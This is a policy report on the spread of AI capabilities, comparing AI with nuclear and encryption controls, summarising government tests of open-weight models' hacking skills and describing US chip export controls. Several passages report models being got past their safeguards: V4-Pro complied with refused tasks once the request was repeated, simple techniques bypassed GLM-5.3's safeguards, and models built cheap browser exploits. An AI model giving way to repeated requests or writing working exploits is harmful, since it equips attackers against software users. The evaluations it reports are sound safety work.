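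Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, is speech that the First Amendment protects. A district judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel. They objected that officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, with no firm deadline for a decision and no proper review by a court. They didn't decide whether the Constitution also protects compiled software, which computers run but people can't easily read.

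Bernstein's victory in the appeals court never became a binding precedent. The court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more of its judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. Another appeals court, however, held in 2000 that the First Amendment covers source code. There is a separate dispute over whether the amendment also covers model weights, which nobody can read as an explanation.

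Faster computers were meanwhile making the limit on key length harder to justify. From 1997 companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977, used keys of this length. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, spent less than $250,000 on a machine to break DES. That July it found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

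At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken around a hundred billion billion years. A programmer can easily add the extra bits, so the export limit kept honest foreign customers on weak products while anyone who downloaded PGP had encryption that no such machine could break.

In January 2000 the administration let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country, after a single technical review. People could publish source code online if they notified the government. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the looser rules to court rulings and executive action. Software companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

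The controls had some effect. For most of a decade, large American companies shipped weaker products abroad, because the government knew who they were and could punish them. But it couldn't do much about a free program that was already on the internet. The controls also did damage that outlasted them. In 2015, 15 years after the rules had gone, researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. This put Americans at risk as well as foreign users.

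Congress eventually took a narrower approach to bomb-making instructions, another kind of dangerous information. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Chemistry teachers can therefore do their jobs without breaking the law, but the instructions also remain online.

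### How AI compares

| | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption in the 1990s | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Usually billions of dollars and years of work by a state | Almost nothing for users | Very high for training a frontier model, low for downloading an open-weight one |
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Large numbers of advanced chips for frontier training, far fewer for running a finished model |
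| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs more material | Fast and free | Fast and almost free once someone has the weights |
| Visibility of the activity | Large plants are hard to hide, though states have hidden smaller ones | Very low on a private computer | High for giant data centres, very low for a model on a private machine |
| Split between civil and military use | Fairly clear, because power reactors don't need bomb-grade material | None, since banks and spies use the same methods | None in most cases |
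| Does the entry cost fall with time? | Slowly, for example when centrifuges replaced older methods | It was tiny from the start | Quickly for a fixed capability, while the frontier becomes more expensive |

AI resembles nuclear technology while a developer is training a frontier model, and it becomes much more like PGP once somebody publishes the weights. Unlike PGP, which ran on any ordinary computer, a large model still needs good chips to run.

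Encryption and AI also differ in what happens after containment fails. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. When it spread, the police lost access to some messages, but the public gained safer banking and shopping. A capable AI model can help attackers as well as defenders, so the good outcome with encryption doesn't show that the spread of powerful AI would turn out equally well.

### The dispute over chips and uranium

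Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for treating chips somewhat like uranium. They compare training a model with enriching uranium, since both are long and expensive processes that a government might be able to monitor. A large training run is detectable because it uses many chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count them. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one, since some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. By comparison, supplier countries control nuclear-related goods that also have civilian uses, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

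In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) proposes a treaty based on the nuclear one. The United States and China would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. He thinks this would serve both countries, because China might move against Taiwan first if it feared an American cyberattack.

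Avoiding such a war is a good reason for the two governments to talk, but Ferguson's proposed treaty targets a fixed level of capability. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others, including makers of open-source models, would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. The nuclear treaty entered into force 25 years after the first bomb, when only five countries had tested one. An agreement on Mythos-level models would have to be ready in about a year, and would then get harder to enforce as the cost of matching them fell.

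Critics of the nuclear analogy doubt that chips will remain a bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. The article cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and predicts that Chinese companies will learn to make better chips themselves. Better algorithms can also produce the same results with less hardware.

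The article overstates the contrast when it says that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials. Natural uranium is fairly common but hard to enrich, just as silicon is common but hard to make into an advanced chip. Khan's customers show that industrial know-how leaks in the nuclear field too. The bigger difference is that a country that obtains centrifuge designs still has to build and run a plant, while someone who obtains a trained model has the finished product.

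Sastry and colleagues accept this point. A nuclear weapon design alone has often not been enough to produce a bomb, so a leaked document does limited harm. But released model weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive training. They also note that chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes a further problem inspectors would have with AI. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so an inspector who finds bomb-grade uranium in a civilian plant has reason to demand an explanation. No such threshold separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, so an inspector who finds 10,000 chips in use would learn very little about what they are being used for.

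AI Frontiers also argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is mostly true of competition between states, where even a crude bomb changes how others treat its owner but a mediocre model changes little. It's less true of crime, because a criminal only needs a model that is good enough for the task.

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, think DeepSeek's cheap open models have already made the nuclear approach to verification insufficient. Nobody can check how a terrorist uses such a model on his own hardware, and the IAEA has no mandate to try. Pan and Cheng suggest taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, to give developers a reason to add safety features or restrict access. The tax might influence a company still deciding whether to publish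 a dangerous model.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object that controls on AI would threaten liberty. States built the system of nuclear controls once and didn't have to rebuild it every few years. Controls on AI would keep weakening as open models caught up, and governments would need more and more power to maintain them, first over chips, then over the release of models, and perhaps even over where researchers may travel. A legislature can stop at chips, but then it has to accept that the controls will only delay the spread.

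### The part that survives

The nuclear analogy still works for the few organisations that can train the largest models. Governments can find out who has enough chips to build the next frontier model, and they can slow some of those organisations down by restricting supplies, as American export controls on AI chips are meant to do. But governments can learn much less about who is using existing models by counting chips.

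The Cold War also produced agreements about behaviour, which don't depend on keeping a technology scarce. Klyman and Piliero cite the American–Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but let both navies keep their ships. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, though neither could stop the other from having the tools. Washington and Beijing could agree to similar limits on how they use AI. Such limits wouldn't restrain criminals, but they might make the most powerful users less dangerous.

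Libya's useless warhead design shows that instructions for a weapon can spread without the weapon spreading too, which also supports controlling the physical steps of a biological attack. Cyberattacks have no comparable physical step, so for them the encryption case is a better guide to how long controls will last.

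## GLM-5.2: how a frontier capability became downloadable in months

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2, a model that is good at programming and at carrying out long tasks on its own. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that anyone could download it from Hugging Face and use it, even commercially, under the permissive MIT licence. On short hacking tasks it was about as good as the best closed models of four months earlier. The encryption case suggested that controls on hacking tools wouldn't last long, and this four-month gap is one measurement of how long a capability stays limited to closed models.

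### The British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April. To measure how far an open-weight model lags, AISI finds the closed model with similar results and counts the months between their release dates.

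One part of the test consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a code. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Of the 70, 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word.)

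GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026. It did so at all four difficulty levels, not just on average. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open model matched the same closed models as before.

The other part is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave every model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, got about as far. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from seven months earlier that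 was not one of the best at hacking.

AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it couldn't sustain such a long task. The institute also trusts the network results less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Together, the two sets of results give a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months that AISI's internal tests had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

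The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The same comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro gave $12.50 and 28 cents. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run, which makes up for some of V4-Pro's unreliability.

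The simulated network has no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-run company. But AISI didn't try to maximise the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they looked. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The test covered only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

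GLM-5.2 caught up only with models from before a big jump in hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat those gains.

### What other testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, reached the same view of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, rating it level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Across all subjects, CAISI found the model similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which makes the general lag about six months.

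Two months earlier, CAISI had measured a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then compares the models' abilities across dates.

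DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of them aren't public. A developer can pick tests that its model does well on, and answers to public tests often end up in training data.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index of capability. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of three months, or about seven points on this index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average since January 2026 at four months and eight points. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Because progress comes in jumps, a lag of a few months can coincide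 with a fairly large gap in capability.

Epoch also has an index for hacking. Its top open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that a model can be close to the frontier in general and still far behind it on a dangerous skill.

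ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model is told about a flaw and must write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that uses the flaw to attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the browser to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

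The gap was smaller on the simulated network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six or seven times. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker with many small, badly defended targets.

The institutes call these results preliminary, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking skill rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions would give a criminal less help than those scores suggest, so the practical gap between them and Kimi K3 was smaller.

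Only weeks later, GLM-5.3 did much better on the hardest exploits. Anthropic found that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this test was between four and five months. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

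Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people worry about open ones. But Z.ai's own claims were at least as strong. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said GLM-5.3 beat two of the best American models at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at exploiting them. If Anthropic's numbers are right, open models repeated at least part of the April jump. The best closed models had improved further by then, but their lead doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

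### Is the lag shrinking?

| Tester | Open-weight models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models, as measured in October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Leading models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
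| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Only AISI reports a clear fall in the lag. Epoch's general lag grew by a month, though that is small enough to be noise. The longer lag for GLM-5.3 doesn't show that AISI's trend has reversed, because the two organisations use different tests. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put the general gap at "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 beat its American rivals on some benchmarks, such as one for building web pages, but its exploit scores suggest a longer lag in hacking.

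The evidence is too limited to say that the lag is shrinking overall. Most estimates fall between four and eight months, so a government that needs longer to prepare for a new capability probably won't have enough time.

All these figures understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because they count from the day a closed model is released. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* attributes this point to Epoch. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The measured lag is four months, but the actual lag is six. The months before release give a society more time to prepare only if the company tells somebody what is coming, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first.

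Open-weight developers can also hold back finished models, which partly offsets this effect. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it did more safety work.

### The ways a capability spreads

Researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same performance from less computing. GLM-5.2 uses one called sparse attention. A standard language model compares each token in a text with every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token only with the earlier tokens most likely to matter. If each token needs only 2,000 comparisons, the total falls to about 200 million. Z.ai could therefore let the model handle longer texts without a matching rise in computing.

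**Published methods.** GLM-5.2 uses a sparse attention method that DeepSeek, a competitor, had published. This is normal in AI, where even the basic design of language models comes from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. Secrecy slows the spread of methods a little. When OpenAI previewed o1, its first model built to reason at length, in September 2024, it didn't explain how it had trained the model. But the preview showed competitors that such a model was possible, which is often the most useful thing for them to know. Four months later DeepSeek published a rival model, R1, and a paper on how it was trained. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis that found R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

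Each generation of chips does more calculations for the same money. In 2024 Epoch estimated this gain at about 30 per cent a year, much slower than the gain from algorithms. Cheaper computation helps anyone who can buy or rent the new chips, which is why the United States restricts their export.

A company can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method called **distillation**. It sends the better model a huge number of questions and programming tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than having the model work out good answers by trial and error, and it doesn't require the better model's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

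In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing so, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which seems too few to explain how good DeepSeek's models are.

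Z.ai wasn't among the three but has faced the same suspicion. Researchers at Graphistry, a data-analysis company, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3.

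The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Claude's answers would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few exploits. If so, the safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills to models trained on its outputs. But this protection can't be very strong, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploits soon afterwards. Z.ai may have trained that skill directly instead of distilling it from another model. Axios reports that Chinese developers are tuning their open models for cyber tasks.

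In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the machines. Customers can leak weights too. In January 2024 someone at a company with early access to a model from Mistral, a French developer, put a copy online.

**Open release.** Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 got the benefit of whatever algorithms, chips and data had gone into it. Open release therefore gives everyone a capability that one company developed through any of the other routes.

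### Who can afford to train a model

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offer a simple model of diffusion in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They combine better algorithms and cheaper chips into one quantity, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training. As it rises, more people can afford to train a model of any given ability (the access effect), and everyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect).

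The performance effect helps rich companies stay ahead. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and a start-up spends $10 million. If the cost of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the start-up needs a little over four years to match what the company can do today. By then, $1 billion buys the company a far better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments can learn about new dangers from those few companies and then have some time before the access effect spreads the same abilities to others.

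The length of that time follows from a short formula. If a fixed capability costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, it costs C/gᵗ after t years. Someone with a budget B can afford it once C/gᵗ equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

If a capability costs $100 million and a group has $100,000, C/B is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 6.9. The group waits about 6.3 years if g is 3 and about 3.9 years if g is 6, so doubling the rate of decline doesn't halve the wait. Having ten times the budget, $1 million, shortens the wait by only about a third, to 4.2 years at g = 3 and 2.6 years at g = 6.

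This makes the wait look more certain than it is. It leaves out skilled staff and data, which a small group may find harder to get than money. It also assumes that g is the same for everyone and stays constant for years.

### How fast costs fall

Estimates of g vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. If chips also improve by 30 per cent a year, the cost of training falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year, with a range of 2.4 to 6.9, which includes the example's values of 3 and 6.

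Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged how widely these gains apply in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tested individual improvements in small models and could explain only a small part of the supposed progress. The biggest gains came from methods that save much more compute on large models than on small ones. If they are right, g is lower for a group with $100,000 than for a company with $100 million, so the small group waits longer than the formula predicts.

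The computing needed to match a model's performance can fall much faster than average. In the data behind its 2026 comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Just over six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher after training with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than an eightieth as many. If the computing needed fell threefold a year, a saving this large would take four years. Epoch marks its Grok 4 figure as speculative, and xAI may have wasted computing. Still, a company that follows others can far outpace the average trend, perhaps because it learns from their papers and outputs.

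The price of using a finished model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. In March 2025 Epoch estimated that the price of reaching a given score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found only a five- to tenfold fall per year. It attributes about threefold of this to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The two studies used different tests and periods. Epoch's fastest declines also covered short stretches of recent data, so its highest figures are a poor guide to the long run.

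In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. The finding was based on general benchmarks, and small models often do worse on long and unfamiliar jobs than their scores suggest. GLM-5.2 is too big for such a card, and CAISI ran it on data-centre chips in the cloud. But if the trend holds for hacking, by about the spring of 2027 a gaming computer could do what Mythos Preview did in April 2026. People could then run such a model without renting chips from a company that could ask questions or keep records.

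### Skipping the wait

The formula assumes that each group trains its own model. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody else has to pay C. Instead of waiting four to six years for the cost of training to fall, the group with $100,000 can wait for somebody with much more money to release a comparable model, which has recently taken four to eight months. It can then spend its $100,000 on using the model, which would pay for more than 2,000 runs of GLM-5.2 against the simulated network at AISI's estimate of $46 each.

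Compute efficiency still matters because it determines how many companies can afford to release a model at the frontier or just behind it. Z.ai had only $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI, and trained GLM-5.2 the following year. As costs fall, more companies can do the same, and any one of them can make the capability public by publishing its model, even if the others keep theirs closed. This is the main difficulty for the rules on open release that China and the United States are debating.

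A working attack now costs very little. Anthropic's testers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined them into an exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

Epoch's researchers tried something similar with Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for security fixes before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this task and got working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords. On the formula's assumptions, someone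 with $1,000 would have to wait six to ten years to train a model that costs $100 million today. GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months when Epoch published its results.

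## American export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. In January 2025 it also put Z.ai on its Entity List, so nobody may supply the company with goods covered by American export law without a licence. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 seventeen months later, though the controls may have delayed the model or made it weaker. Chips are the first place in the chain where a state can act, and probably the easiest, but controlling them affects the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones.

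### Why chips are easier to control than files

Like uranium, chips are physical goods that a state can count and withhold, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues point out that computing power is also easy to measure.

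American regulators measure a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023, does almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. Regulators can add up the TPP of all the chips in a building and set a legal limit on the total, but they have no comparable measure for algorithms.

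### From the first rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The Bureau wanted to stop China from buying such chips and from learning to make them.

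At first a chip needed a licence only if it calculated fast and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test, which restricted these chips too. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had more memory than the H100 but only about 15 per cent of its calculating speed, so it was poor at training models but rather good at running them.

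The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, divided the world's countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country was limited to roughly 50,000 H100-class chips up to 2027, although trusted data-centre companies could get more. A buyer in this tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

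The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It didn't cover open-weight models, since American export law doesn't generally apply to what anyone can already download. It also excluded any closed model weaker than the best open one, because there was little point in guarding it. Each strong open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule protected.

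Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and allied governments. The administration formally repealed the rule 18 months later. The repeal also removed the control on weights, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department had separately required a licence for foreigners to access two Anthropic models, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

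### Selling to China after all

The Trump administration has changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 chip, which stopped the sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

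In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. An American laboratory had to test the chips, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and the United States charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through on their way to China. Shipments to China and Macau also couldn't exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States. Such a limit keeps China behind the United States, but lets China buy more computing power as American demand grows.

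Chinese companies needed Beijing's permission as well as Washington's to import Nvidia's H200 chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. The next month Beijing let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's American allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express. Beijing wants its technology companies to use Chinese chips.

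On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them and closely related chips in three months. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company's interim chief executive didn't explain why.

These reversals are a non-technical weakness of chip controls. The officials who restrict sales can also promote them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, pressured his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who knew of the pressure.

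### Renting chips in a third country

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one abroad and use it over the internet. The October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting out computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became among the biggest importers of AI chips. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says that the delay in replacing the Diffusion Rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

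The United States began restricting remote access to advanced AI chips on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and other embargoed places access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one data centre.

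The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Separately, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that suppliers also need a licence for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

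The rule requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns each company that rents from them, and an exporter must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This gives the American government information about large users that it didn't have before, but somewhat reduces commercial privacy. The rule hardly affects a student who rents one chip for a weekend.

The Bureau's legal authority is less certain. It used to advise that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to widen its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered such sales, which would make many past deals illegal. Courts may well want to examine that claim. The Bureau's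 own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to the Bureau.

### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many restricted chips smugglers take to China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the figure for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence came largely from journalists' reports about particular sellers and shipments. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people involved in the trade, and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the American government restricted the H20.

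Prosecutions show a smaller part of the smuggling trade in more detail. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said people in the smuggling network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

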